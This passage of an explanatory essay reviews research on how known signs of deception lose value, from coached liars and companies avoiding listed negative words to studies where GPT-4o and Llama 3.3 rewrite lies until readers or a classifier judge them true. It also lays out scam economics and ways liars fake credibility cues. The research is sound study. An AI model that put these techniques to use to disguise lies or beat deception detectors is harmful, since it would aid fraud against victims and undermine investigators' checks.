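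| Weight on the sign (β) | Share of variation that reflects η | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

A reader who had studied only ungamed messages would give the sign a weight of 1 and do no better than someone who ignored it. A reader who noticed the gaming and kept adjusting would settle at 0.68, the best weight for the messages that senders produce in response to that weight. But the error is lowest at 0.59. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 reduces gaming, which improves accuracy by more than the slightly poorer use of the information harms it.

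Sticking to 0.59 is hard. Once senders have responded to the lower weight, the sign becomes more reliable, and the messages now arriving would justify a weight of 0.74. But if readers raise the weight, the gaming returns. An individual reader has no reason to hold out, since deceivers respond to readers in general and won't notice one person's restraint. Frankel and Kartik make a similar point about credit scores, which a bank can't use less than fully without losing out to its competitors. A search engine or a large platform can commit to a lower weight more easily, because the people who game its rankings respond to its policy in particular. An education ministry might do something similar by teaching that a sign should count for only a little.

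Frankel and Kartik, in *Muddled Information* (2019), found that letting more observers see people's actions can make those actions less informative to the original observers. So a warning sign that helps a few fraud investigators may help them less after every school has taught it.

These figures overstate how useful signs of deception are. The model assumes that x would reveal η perfectly if nobody gamed it, but most real signs of lying were almost useless to begin with. Still, the model shows that the best weight is lower than the one suggested by studies of liars who had not yet adapted.

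Gaming a sign doesn't always make it less informative. *Stakes and Signals* examines a standardised test in Brazil that similar students took either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the entrance exam, which fits with wealthier families paying for preparation. Yet the entrance exam scores were better at predicting students' results at college, perhaps because the ability to prepare for a test is also useful there. Frankel and Kartik allow for this, and note that their advice can reverse when the reader cares enough about gaming ability (γ) as well as the underlying trait (η). But readers seldom want to reward skill at deception. Frankel and Kartik suggest, for example, that sellers who pay for fake reviews may also tend to cut corners on their products. The Brazilian result would be more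 relevant to a sign that takes useful work to produce, such as a reference that an honest writer has to read before citing.

### Deceivers who want sceptics to notice

Some deceivers leave a famous warning sign in place. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) considers a collection of scam emails that promise a share of a fortune. The money supposedly came from Nigeria in 51% of them, and from another West African country in a further 34%. Many people associate Nigeria with scams, and the writers made up almost everything else, so it is odd that they didn't name another country.

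Herley's explanation is that scammers also have to worry about false positives, the people who reply but never pay. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but each reply begins a long correspondence, which wastes the scammer's time if the person backs out. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone who would eventually see through it and leaves the few who might pay.

In his model, a scammer makes a net profit of G from each person who pays and loses C on each person who doesn't. If d is the share of people who would pay, pursuing everyone is profitable only when

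d > C / (G + C)

If one person in 100 would pay, G has to be more than 99 times C. Herley thinks the share for this scam may be one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, so the scammer has to be very selective.

Made-up figures show how this reverses the usual incentive to hide a sign. Suppose each victim hands over £1,000, and corresponding with each person who replies costs £20. A blatant email draws 200 replies and 20 victims, for a profit of £16,000. A polished version draws 2,000 replies and 30 victims. It takes in £10,000 more, but the correspondence costs £36,000 more, so the scammer loses £10,000 overall. Hiding the sign is unprofitable mainly because the scammer wastes time on sceptics who would have ignored the blatant email.

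If software can carry on each correspondence for 10p, the blatant email earns £19,980 and the polished one £29,800. With these figures, the polished email earns more once a correspondence costs less than about £5.56, which is the extra £10,000 it brings in divided by the 1,800 extra replies. Herley wrote before such software was practical, but he notes that when a correspondence costs nothing, as with spam, a scammer has no reason to leave anyone out. Cheap automated conversation would also weaken a defence he recommends, wasting scammers' time with plausible replies from people who will never pay. Some expenses would remain, such as recruiting people to move stolen money, but these arise mainly with victims who pay, so they give the scammer little reason to repel sceptics.

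Herley's explanation is ingenious, but he has no direct evidence for it. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he counts the emails people sent without knowing which ones succeeded. Beginners might be copying an old format because they can't produce anything better, while a smaller number of more convincing emails makes most of the money. On that account too, cheap text generation would remove the sign, because beginners could then produce a better story. Under either explanation, seeing through a Nigerian email teaches a reader little about handling a scam designed for sceptics.

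### How much of a known sign survives

A sign can keep some validity after it becomes widely known, because not every deceiver will have a reason to adapt or be able to. Some will find that changing takes too much money or effort, or will need the feature that gives them away. Others will be writing to people who don't act on the sign, or will want it to keep sceptics away. Some won't know that the sign gives them away, or won't be skilled enough to hide or fake it.

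In the example at the start of this section, the sign appeared in 60% of deceptive messages and 20% of honest ones. If a share a of the deceivers who used to show it now hide it, and honest writers don't change, its validity in percentage points is

60 × (1 − a) − 20

The sign's validity stays above zero as long as fewer than two-thirds of deceivers hide it. If half do, the sign still appears in 30% of deceptive messages, and its validity is 10 points instead of 40. In the example, five-sixths of deceivers hid the sign, so it became more common in honest messages than in deceptive ones.

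The formula probably overstates how useful the surviving sign is, because it counts every deceptive message equally. Deceivers with the most to gain are the most likely to find adapting worthwhile, so the messages that still carry the sign will tend to be those with less at stake.

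## What have people done once the signs were known?

Psychologists have taught liars the list that professionals use to assess them, then measured how much better the liars did. The list, *Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (CBCA), has 19 features that should be more common in true accounts than in invented ones, so a liar who wants a good score has to fake them. Trained assessors score each feature from a transcript of the statement. Steller and Köhnken compiled the list in 1989, and assessors have used it mainly on children's testimony in sexual offence cases.

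Some of these features, such as snatches of conversation or odd details, suggest a true account because they should be hard to invent. Others, such as correcting oneself, admitting to gaps in memory and doubting one's own testimony, are easy to produce, but liars may avoid them for fear of making a bad impression. The easy ones seem likely to become less reliable once the signs are known, because anyone who reads the list learns that they make an account more credible.

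### Coached liars

In *Effect of Informing Liars About Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, Vrij, Kneller and Mann (2000) randomly divided 45 people into three groups. Truth tellers described a video they had just watched. Uninformed liars received only an outline of the video and had to describe it as if they had seen it. Informed liars did the same, but learned about CBCA first.

The informed liars scored about as well as the truth tellers and significantly better than the uninformed liars. A statistical formula based on total scores could not distinguish the informed liars from the truth tellers, and a British CBCA expert judged most of them truthful. But with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around one standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a tendency for informed liars to score somewhat below truth tellers. The evidence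 that they improved on uninformed liars is firmer, because that difference was significant even in a small sample.

A later experiment replaced the video with an event involving the participants themselves. In *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*, Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues tested 180 people, from six-year-olds to undergraduates. Truth tellers played Connect 4 with an experimenter while a visitor came in and wiped some formulas off the blackboard. Most of the liars neither played the game nor saw a visitor. The experimenter told them that she had wiped the board herself, and asked them to say that a visitor had interrupted a game and done it. Participants expected money or a present if the interviewer believed them.

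Everyone received at least light coaching, which was advice to give plenty of detail. Half also received heavy coaching. Except for the youngest children, they learned eight things to do, such as reporting what people said, describing their own feelings and mentioning a mishap like dropping some of the game's discs. The experimenter also told them to admit forgetting small things and to correct themselves freely. They rehearsed the story with her, and she asked about anything they had left out. The lesson took less than ten minutes. Truth tellers received the same lesson, applied to what had really happened.

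Assessors who didn't know which coaching each person had received then scored the transcripts on CBCA and on a rival list, *Reality Monitoring*, which comes from research on how people distinguish memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. We experience real events through the senses, so a true account should contain more sights, sounds, places and times. An invented account should contain more reasoning, such as "I must have had my coat on, as it was very cold that night".

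| Average score | Truth tellers, light coaching | Liars, light coaching | Truth tellers, heavy coaching | Liars, heavy coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBCA (0 to 15) | 6.50 | 5.80 | about 7.0 | about 6.6 |
| Reality Monitoring (0 to 5) | 3.95 | 2.65 | 3.60 | 2.95 |

The two approximate figures follow from the published overall averages if the groups were of equal size. They suggest that heavily coached liars scored about the same on CBCA as lightly coached truth tellers. This is the relevant comparison if liars study the list and honest people don't.

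When both truth tellers and liars were heavily coached, the gap in their CBCA scores fell from a d of about 0.5 to about 0.2 and was no longer statistically significant. But the drop itself was not significant either, so it could be due to chance. Accuracy also had little room to fall, since the scores classified only 60% of even lightly coached people correctly. And because everyone had at least heard that detail helps, the experiment can't show how CBCA performs against liars with no coaching at all.

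Reality Monitoring did better, with 74% correct among lightly coached people. Heavy coaching reduced the gap between liars and truth tellers from a d of about 1.5 to about 0.7, and this time the change was statistically significant. Liars' scores went up and truth tellers' went down. Coaching people to describe feelings and reactions may have drawn out more of the reasoning that Reality Monitoring counts against a speaker. Reality Monitoring still separated the two groups mainly because it started with a much larger gap than the other list. No one had coached the liars to beat it, though both lists reward detail and reported speech. A liar who had studied Reality Monitoring might have closed more of the gap.

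The benefit of heavy coaching depended on age.

| Age group | CBCA score, light coaching | CBCA score, heavy coaching |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 | 5.29 | 5.31 |
| 11–12 | 5.63 | 6.94 |
| 14–15 | 6.36 | 7.13 |
| Undergraduates | 6.86 | 7.64 |

These scores combine liars and truth tellers. The youngest children gained nothing, which is mildly reassuring for a method designed for children's testimony, but they learned only three of the features. In an earlier experiment with the same set-up, *Will the truth come out* (2002), the researchers tried the full lesson on young children and gave up because some clearly didn't understand it. An adult with weeks to prepare a child might teach the child more than an experimenter did in ten minutes.

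Coaching doesn't always help older speakers either. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficacy of Using Countermeasures in a Model Statement Interview*, interviewed 201 students in Lebanon, Mexico and South Korea about a trip to a city. Truth tellers had made the trip, while liars had never been to the city and had up to 20 minutes to research it online. The interviewers looked for complications, such as broken air conditioning at the hotel, which truth tellers mention more often. They also looked for common knowledge about a place, such as the Mona Lisa being in the Louvre, and excuses for having nothing to report, both more common among liars. Before the interview, some students read an explanation of these signs, and some read about the interview method, in which the interviewer plays a recording of a very detailed account on another subject to show how much to say. Neither explanation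 helped the liars. Truth tellers still gave more details and more complications, by about the same margin as when nobody had read anything.

Coaching failed here under conditions that made faking harder than it would be for a determined liar who reads the same information a week in advance. The students read an information sheet, whereas the speakers in the blackboard experiment rehearsed with a coach who noticed what was missing. The students also received the sheet after preparing their stories, and they had little to gain because the penalty for an unconvincing performance was having to write a statement. Still, the result shows that people can know what to add to a story without being able to add it.

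### What liars would rather leave out

Liars who haven't seen the list have their own ideas about what sounds honest. Maier, Niehaus and colleagues (2018), in *The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers*, asked 135 people to imagine that they would lose a valued job unless they could convincingly lie to the boss about why they were late. Participants rated how including each of 24 features, most of them from CBCA, would affect their credibility, from −2 (greatly weaken it) to +2 (greatly strengthen it). Some of the averages are below.

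| Feature | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Emotions and feelings | +0.71 |
| Everyday routines | +0.54 |
| When things happened | +0.20 |
| Where things happened | +0.07 |
| What people said to each other | 0.00 |
| Admitting to gaps in memory | −0.21 |
| Unexpected complications | −0.34 |
| Spontaneous corrections | −0.92 |
| Superfluous details | −0.96 |
| Unusual details | −0.97 |
| Raising doubts about oneself | −1.24 |

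Participants in the 2018 study said they would add ordinary details to a false story and leave out anything odd, irrelevant or hesitant. Two earlier German studies found much the same, but one shows that the choice depends on the lie. Its participants imagined making a false accusation of rape, and they would have avoided criticising themselves or making excuses for the accused. The participants in the 2018 study, with only a job at stake, thought that both would help. In all these studies people said what they would do, so the results don't show what they would manage to say in an interview.

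The ratings help explain why coaching can work so quickly. A liar who leaves out corrections only because they seem damaging needs just one sentence of advice to start adding them, and the heavy coaching in the blackboard experiment included that sentence. Features that liars would like to add but can't describe in detail from memory, such as an everyday routine, should stay useful as signs for longer.

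Complications may be hard to fake as well as unattractive to liars, because an invented story follows the usual pattern of such events and a complication has to break it. The liars in the 2020 experiment, who had read that complications sound honest, still mentioned fewer than truth tellers did. Maier and colleagues also describe a 1997 study that picked out children whose invented accounts scored higher on CBCA overall than their true ones. Three features still separated the true accounts from the invented ones: unexpected complications, mentions of related events outside the story, and accurate descriptions of something the speaker didn't understand. The last is particularly awkward to fake, because the liar has to understand the thing to describe it and then pretend not to.

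### Lies inside true stories

Liars can avoid much of this work by telling the truth most of the time. Someone hiding where they were on Wednesday evening can describe their real Tuesday evening at a friend's house and say it happened on Wednesday. Psychologists call this an embedded lie. Verigin (2019), in *The Effect of Embedded Lies on the Verbal Quality of Statements*, surveyed 194 people about how they lie. Those who considered themselves good at it, which nobody tested, named embedding as their most common strategy.

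Three experiments then tested how embedding lies among truths affects an account. In the first, 144 people gave statements that combined true and false parts, which they tried to keep consistent. A lie surrounded by truth was more detailed than a lie surrounded by other lies, but the strategy also had a drawback, because people gave less detail in an opening part when the next part was going to be a lie.

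The second experiment, with 111 people, found no difference in richness of detail between embedded lies and complete inventions. Embedded lies were also less detailed, less clear and less plausible than truths told at the same point in a true story. Embedding therefore doesn't seem to make the false part much better. It helps the liar because less of the statement is false, so somebody who follows the detailedness rule and gives the whole statement one score will be scoring mostly true material.

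In the third experiment, Verigin tried an obvious remedy by telling some of the 148 judges to compare the suspect part of a statement with the rest. They were no more accurate than the other judges. The two parts did differ, at least in the second experiment, but judges could not detect the difference by reading, much like the informed readers in the study by Izotovas and colleagues.

### Companies and the list of negative words

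Companies have months to write their annual reports, while liars in laboratory studies have only minutes to prepare. Companies also have lawyers to check the reports and a share price that may depend on how investors read them. Researchers can compare millions of company documents from before and after a list of signs was published, which is rare in this field. These signs indicate bad news rather than lying, but the writers have a similar motive to avoid them.

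*When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) examined how to measure the tone of American annual reports. Researchers had usually counted the negative words in a general Harvard dictionary developed by psychologists and sociologists. This worked badly because almost three-quarters of the words it counted as negative were words such as "tax", "cost" and "liability", which aren't negative in finance, or "vice", which usually came from "vice-president". Loughran and McDonald compiled 2,337 words that usually are negative in finance, such as "felony", "misstatement" and "restated". Companies whose reports contained more of them had lower share returns over the next few days. Their word lists were also related to allegations of accounting fraud and to admissions of weak financial controls.

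Investors soon began using the list in their software. Loughran told Quartz, in *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use*, that "it's just robot-land out there now". The list is still in use, and *Disclosed Human-Capital Disruption and Firm-Specific Risk* (2026) scores call transcripts with its March 2026 edition.

In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) examined about 325,000 annual and quarterly reports filed between 2004 and 2016 to see whether companies responded to being read by software. To tell which companies expected software to read their reports, they used the US securities regulator's logs of who had downloaded filings from its website in those years. They counted any internet address that downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day as a machine. By this measure, machine downloads rose from about 361,000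 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads. A company whose filings had attracted many machine downloads over the previous year could expect more.

If companies were avoiding words on the new list because of the software, the change should begin after 2011, be larger at companies with many machine readers, and affect words on the new list more than words in the Harvard dictionary. All three predictions held. Up to 2011, the third of filings with the most expected machine readers and the third with the fewest showed similar trends in their use of newly listed words relative to Harvard words. The two groups then diverged as the heavily machine-read companies cut back on the newly listed words. Their use of Harvard words showed no similar fall.

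The effect was real but small. An average filing contained 1.63 listed negative words per 100. After 2011, an increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads went with a further drop of 0.09 to 0.11 of these words per 100, or about 5% of the average. In a report of 20,000 words, that would be about 20 fewer negative words out of 326.

Loughran and McDonald had also published lists of words about litigation, words about uncertainty, strong words such as "always" and weak words such as "possibly". Companies with many machine readers used fewer of all these words too. They avoided both confident and hesitant language, presumably because investors had reacted badly to each.

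The Harvard dictionary is a weaker comparison than it appears. It includes words such as "tax" and "liability", which a company uses about as often in a good year as in a bad one. If heavily machine-read companies had less bad news after 2011, they would have used fewer of the newly listed words and about as many Harvard ones, even if nobody was writing for machines. Cao and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting for company size, profitability, sales growth and share returns, and the similar paths before 2011 also support their explanation. Drafts of the word list had been online since 2009, so some companies may have started avoiding its words before 2011, but that would have made the break in 2011 less sharp.

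Their ranking of the most-avoided words deserves more doubt. "Restructuring", "termination" and "restatement" top the list, and each appeared less often per filing in 2012–2016 than in 2004–2010. But the earlier period includes a financial crisis, when companies had more restructurings and terminations to report, and the ranking does not separate companies with many machine readers from those with few.

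The journal version, *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), adds that the effect was stronger at companies that had more to gain, such as those needing outside finance, or less to lose from lawsuits, as one would expect if companies weigh the benefit of adapting against the risk. The paper also reports that companies responded similarly to BERT, a language model released in 2018 that can judge tone from context, so replacing a fixed list with better software evidently didn't end the adjustment.

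These companies were managing their tone, which doesn't prove that any of them deceived anyone. A company that describes its accounts as "revised" instead of "restated" may be reporting the same fact, and Cao and colleagues say that companies generally try to strike the right tone without being explicitly dishonest. The study shows that writers with money at stake will change their wording to suit a published list. Deceivers could do the same, but the study doesn't show how many do.

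If companies avoid some listed negative words and soften the sentences around others, the words they still use may mean less. Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, tested this on annual reports from 1997 to 2018. They used software that represents each word by the words that usually appear near it, and retrained it on each year's reports. A negative word scored as strongly negative if its contexts were like those of other negative words and unlike those of positive ones. On average, the listed negative words became less negative over the period, while the positive words held steady. The negative words weakened less, or not at all, in financial news, where journalists have no reason to flatter the company, and in the question-and-answer part of conference calls, where executives have little time to choose their words.

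Part of the reason was that the share of sentences containing both negative and positive words roughly doubled. A sentence such as "despite the loss, we achieved strong growth in new markets" still contains the bad news, but a reader may notice it less.

Overall, negative words' share of the text rose by 85% between 1997 and 2018, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to companies' growing fear of lawsuits. This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' result, since companies with many machine readers could use fewer negative words than they otherwise would have while every company used more than before. But it means the words could have become less informative because of routine legal warnings, without anyone trying to fool a machine.

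Second, the timing doesn't show that the 2011 list was the cause. Zheng and colleagues found that the words were less negative after 2011 than before, but the same was true of 2002, when American law began to require more disclosure of risks. A steady decline over the whole period would produce both results. Words that were also in the Harvard dictionary, which researchers had been using for longer, lost more of their force, which is better evidence that awareness mattered. Even so, the word list would be a clearer example of Goodhart's law if the decline had begun in 2011.

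The list kept some of its value. Negative words that still appeared in strongly negative contexts predicted poor share returns, lower earnings and accounting fraud. An increase of one standard deviation in their use raised the odds of fraud by about 20%. Negative words that appeared in less negative contexts predicted none of these. An analyst can therefore keep using the list by recalculating every year which words still signal bad news, but someone who learned it in 2011 and never revised it would be counting many words that no longer do.

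### The padlock, bad spelling and blinking

Ordinary internet users have also learned signs that later became unreliable. For years, banks and security trainers told people to look for a padlock in the browser's address bar. The padlock meant that the connection was encrypted, so outsiders couldn't read what passed between the user and the site, but it didn't mean that the site's owner was honest. PhishLabs, a security company, found a padlock on 25% of phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords or card details) in the third quarter of 2017 and on 49% a year later. By the end of 2020, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, put the figure at 84%.

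Some phishers used the padlock deliberately. In June 2019 the FBI warned that criminals were exploiting people's trust in it. But encryption was also spreading across the whole web. According to Google, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported it in 2013, while by 2023 more than 95% of the pages that people loaded in Chrome on Windows were encrypted. The certificates that sites needed to show a padlock had become free, and many hosting companies installed them automatically, so a phisher who had never thought about the padlock would often have ended up with one. We can't tell from the figures how much each cause contributed. Either way, once nearly every site displayed the padlock, it couldn't help users distinguish honest sites from fake ones, and Google removed it from Chrome's address bar in September 2023.

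Bad spelling has also become a less useful warning sign. Many phishing emails came from people writing in a second language, so mistakes were a fair sign of a scam, at least when scammers weren't making them on purpose to put off sceptics. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that criminals could already use generative AI to write to victims without the spelling, grammar and translation errors that often give phishing away. Some criminals surely want to remove a known sign, but anyone who asks a chatbot for an email in English gets correct spelling, even if they weren't trying to hide anything. Honest people with poor spelling use the same tools, so the few who don't are now more likely to look suspicious. The centre's advice to the public focuses on tactics such as claiming authority, creating urgency or playing on emotions. Urgency is harder for a scammer to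 give up than spelling mistakes, because a victim who takes an hour to think may ring the bank.

Blinking was useful as a sign for the shortest time, and in this case there is some direct evidence of evasion. In June 2018 Yuezun Li, Ming-Ching Chang and Siwei Lyu, in *In Ictu Oculi*, proposed detecting faked videos of faces by how seldom the faces blinked. People at rest blink about 17 times a minute. The software behind the fakes was trained on photographs, few of which showed closed eyes, so the faces it generated hardly blinked. Lyu told *Wired* later that year that within weeks of the paper going online, his team received anonymous emails with links to fake videos in which people blinked more normally.

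Whoever sent the links evidently knew about the paper and wanted its authors to know that the sign had failed. The paper probably led to an earlier fix, but people trying to make realistic faces had a reason to fix the problem even if nobody was using it to catch them, and they could do so simply by adding pictures of closed eyes to the training material.

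## Can language models make lies pass the tests that people are taught?

The coached liars in the blackboard experiment had to learn the signs and then work them into a story themselves. The students in the 2020 interviews read about the signs but still couldn't work them in. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write more of it, can add the signs for anyone who pastes in a lie. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested how well the detailedness rule still works when liars have this help.

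### Lies rewritten for readers who look for detail

Kleinberg and his co-authors took 243 true stories and 262 invented ones from an existing collection. People who wrote the true stories described a memorable event from the previous six months and summarised it in two or three sentences. Those who wrote the invented stories received only a summary and wrote about the event as if it had happened to them.

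In Study 1, the model GPT-4-turbo rewrote every invented story twice. One version was meant to be believable, and the other also included details that nobody could check, because liars tend to prefer those. Then 981 people judged ten stories each. Some followed the detailedness rule, and the others rated how truthful each story seemed, using any signs they liked. The table gives the difference between true and invented stories as d, based on the average of about three ratings per story. A positive value means that the true stories scored higher.

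| Version of the invented stories | Detailedness rule | Any signs they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Rewritten to be believable | 0.21 | −0.25 |
| Rewritten with uncheckable details | 0.09 | −0.22 |

With the original stories, the rule gave readers a small advantage (an AUC of 0.58), while readers free to use any sign had none. Once the model had rewritten the lies to be believable, those readers found them more truthful than the true stories. The model may simply have tidied up the lies, while the true stories kept any clumsy sentences. Honest people can use the same tools, but neither study rewrote the true stories, so we don't know how readers would do if both liars and honest people had help.

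Study 1 is weaker evidence against the rule than it appears in the table. Each value of d is uncertain by about 0.23 in either direction, so a fall from 0.30 to 0.21 could easily be due to chance. The reported d of 0.09 is also doubtful, because the average ratings published beside it imply a d of about 0.23.

Study 2 made a cleaner comparison. A newer model, GPT-4o, again rewrote every lie twice, but this time one version was meant to convince readers who take detail as a sign of truth, and the other was meant to fool a text classifier, a program that sorted the stories into true and invented. The classifier counted words and short phrases. GPT-4o was given the ten that most affected the classifier's ratings (many of them about time, such as "ago", "year" and "recent") and the classifier's truthfulness rating for the original lie. Another 302 people then judged the stories, all using the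 detailedness rule.

| Version of the invented stories | Readers using the rule (d) | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from Study 1 | 0.30 | 64% |
| Aimed at readers using the rule | −0.04 | 63% |
| Aimed at the classifier | 0.36 | 51% |

Each rewrite defeated the test it targeted, while the other test worked about as well as before. This rules out the simplest explanation, that a fluent program makes any lie convincing. The same model wrote both versions, and readers lost their advantage only when the model had been told they were looking for detail. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant (p = 0.002), which makes Study 2 more convincing than Study 1.

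A deceiver can easily learn about a test that schools teach. Using two unrelated tests might help, since the classifier still caught many of the lies that fooled readers. But nobody in the study asked a model to beat both tests at once, and a deceiver who knew about both would have good reason to try.

The lies rewritten for readers averaged 242 words against 360 for the true stories, yet readers rated the two as equally detailed, at 6.9 out of 10. These rewrites used less common words than the ones for the classifier, which may have made them seem richer. Counting words alone would have separated lies from truths quite well (d = 0.83). But this test wouldn't work for long, because the researchers had told the model to keep each lie near its original length, and a deceiver could ask for a longer one.

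The model succeeded without changing the story. Another 244 people rated how realistically each text followed from the summary it was based on, and the rewritten lies scored 3.83 and 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.89 for the originals.

### How far the result goes

The detailedness rule had only a small advantage in this experiment, a d of about 0.3, and rewriting removed it. In the original studies of the rule, which mostly used accounts of the past few minutes or of a simple errand, d was often around 1. Here the true stories were up to six months old, the liars worked from a summary of something that had really happened, and no interviewer asked for more detail. Rewriting might reduce an advantage of 1 without removing it.

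Study 2 also had no unmodified lies, so the only baseline is the 0.30 from Study 1, which came from different readers. The claim that the classifier version did not harm readers depends on that baseline, though the contrast between the two rewrites does not. The margin of error on the −0.04 estimate also allows for a remaining advantage of up to about 0.2.

Nobody warned the readers that a program might have rewritten the lies. But a warning seems unlikely to have made the rule work, because readers who began to distrust rich detail would no longer be following it and would start rejecting the most detailed true stories.

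The texts in the experiment were personal stories, with details of events the writer remembered or invented. In a misleading argument like the pension article, detail means figures and references. A model can supply those just as quickly, but the experiment didn't test whether readers would take them as signs of honesty.

Two other features of the design probably make the threat look smaller than it is now. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o are several generations behind current models, and they had one attempt at each rewrite, with no feedback from readers.

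A liar can sometimes defeat the rule of looking for detail without any software. In an experiment with Arabic speakers, *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* found that 43% of observers who were not told what to look for recognised a lying interviewee, compared with only 23% of those told to look for detail. Observers rated the truthful interviewee as more detailed than the liar, but the liar evidently gave enough detail to pass. Because there was only one liar, the size of the drop may be due more to that person than to the rule.

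### Rewriting against a trained classifier

If readers struggle to detect lies, software might do it instead. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of 3,653 classifiers trained to tell true statements from deceptive ones. Their average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were deceptive. Classifiers built on large language models did no better than older statistical methods. Trained people who score statements by hand, using lists such as Criteria-Based Content Analysis, reach about 70%. Accuracy fell by about five percentage points when researchers tested a classifier on a different collection of statements from the one used to train it.

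An accuracy of 74.4% is better than the 54% that people achieve unaided, but it isn't enough to act on where lies are rare. If a classifier correctly classified 74.4% of each kind of message, and 50 of 1,000 messages were deceptive, it would flag 37 deceptive messages and 243 honest ones.

These figures also come almost entirely from liars who weren't writing to beat a classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and a language model to try to beat one. They took the same collection of stories, shortened to about 500 characters, and used a classifier that judged 78% of them correctly. They then chose stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence. The people and the model had to rewrite one story at a time so that the classifier changed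 its verdict, while keeping the meaning and roughly the length. They had up to ten attempts, and after each one they saw the classifier's new verdict and confidence.

The researchers used Llama 3.3, the most effective of the three models they tried. They later had it paraphrase the same stories once each, without mentioning truth or deception, to measure the effect of rewording alone. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

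| Who rewrote the story | Lies that passed as true | Truths that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Model, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Model, first attempt only | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Model, plain paraphrase, one attempt | 35.4% | 0.8% |

More than a third of the lies passed merely because a model had reworded them. Someone who uses a chatbot to improve their English might therefore get a lie past this classifier without trying to. Part of that figure may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers picked lies with unusually high scores, and almost any change would lower such scores a little. This affects both single-attempt rows, so the 18-point difference between them is a fairer measure of what the model gained from knowing the aim.

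The rise from 53.8% to 90.6% came from further attempts. We can't tell how much of it was due to the feedback and how much to more tries, but a deceiver with access to the classifier gets both. A fraudster can repeatedly test drafts on public lie-detection software, but can't ask a victim to score ten versions of the same email.

The model also took fewer attempts than people to reach its best result at disguising lies, averaging 2.4 compared with 4.2.

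### Why the model could not make truths look false

The right-hand column shows that the model was worse at making truths look false than at making lies look true. Pfründer and colleagues measured what had changed in each text, and their results help explain the difference. When people wanted a lie to look true, they raised its score on Reality Monitoring, which means they described more of what a person saw, heard and did and used fewer words about thinking. When they wanted a truth to look false, they did the opposite. The model raised the score and made the prose more complex in both tasks, so even the truths it tried to disguise as lies carried signs of truth.

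Pfründer and colleagues suggest that the cause is training. Developers train models to be helpful and honest, and in practice honesty often means getting facts right. A model might therefore treat deception as a matter of false facts and not learn how a liar sounds. They add that disguising a lie may be easier regardless of training, because it only requires removing the features that lead the classifier to flag it, and a thorough rewrite removes many of them at once.

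Neither explanation has been tested directly. A simpler possibility is that this classifier happens to rate Llama's ordinary style as truthful, which would also explain why so many lies passed after a plain paraphrase. The failure may also be partly specific to Llama. Qwen 3, another of the three models, reduced the classifier's confidence in true stories by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with about 10 for Llama.

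The weakness should not reassure readers much, since deceivers usually want lies to look true, but it would matter to somebody trying to discredit an honest witness. The human participants changed the right signs in the right direction, which fits Hartwig and Bond's view that people know more about deception than they can put into words. Participants may have learned some of this from the classifier's feedback, although Pfründer and colleagues found evidence against that.

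The 90.6% is the share of lies that fooled one classifier, which was not very good. It was right only 51% to 59% of the time on four other collections, including hotel reviews and trial transcripts, so it had evidently learned a good deal about this set of stories but not much about lying in general. The comparison with people is also slightly uneven, because the researchers dropped the 70 human rewrites that strayed furthest from the original meaning but didn't need to drop any of the model's for that reason.

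More importantly, no human judged these rewrites for honesty. A separate group of 349 people read them, but only to say whether each text followed from its summary. Readers might have been harder to fool, since lies aimed at a classifier still seemed less detailed than the truth in Study 2 by Kleinberg and colleagues. But Llama's rewrites scored higher on the kind of description that readers take for detail.

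If honest and dishonest people all had a model reword their stories with no other aim, this classifier would still catch about 65% of the lies in the sample and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the truths. The real figures would be worse, because the sample contained the stories that were easiest for the classifier. But the result suggests that widespread use of writing tools would do less damage than people using them to beat the test.

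### Is it enough to recognise that a machine wrote it?

Recognising AI writing is a different skill from detecting deception, though some people hope to avoid the problem by learning it. If 60% of honest job applicants and 60% of dishonest ones use a chatbot for their cover letters, AI authorship has a validity of zero as a warning sign. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers judged both who wrote a news item and whether it was true, and they could evidently get one right and the other wrong. For genuine news written by AI, they were right about the author 44.6% of the time and about the truth 65.8% of the time. For fake news written by AI, the figures were 58.6% and 75.1%.

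Research on authorship is still useful here, because it includes good tests of what happens when a writer knows which signs readers rely on.

In an early study from the time of GPT-3, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people whether job, dating and holiday rental profiles were written by a human or by AI. Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, and neither a cash reward nor immediate feedback helped. They shared some rules of thumb. They took family topics and the word "I" as signs of a human author, although both were equally common in AI profiles, and they took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although humans made more of them. Nonsense and repetition did indicate AI, and participants who used only those two signs would have been right 58.8% of the time.

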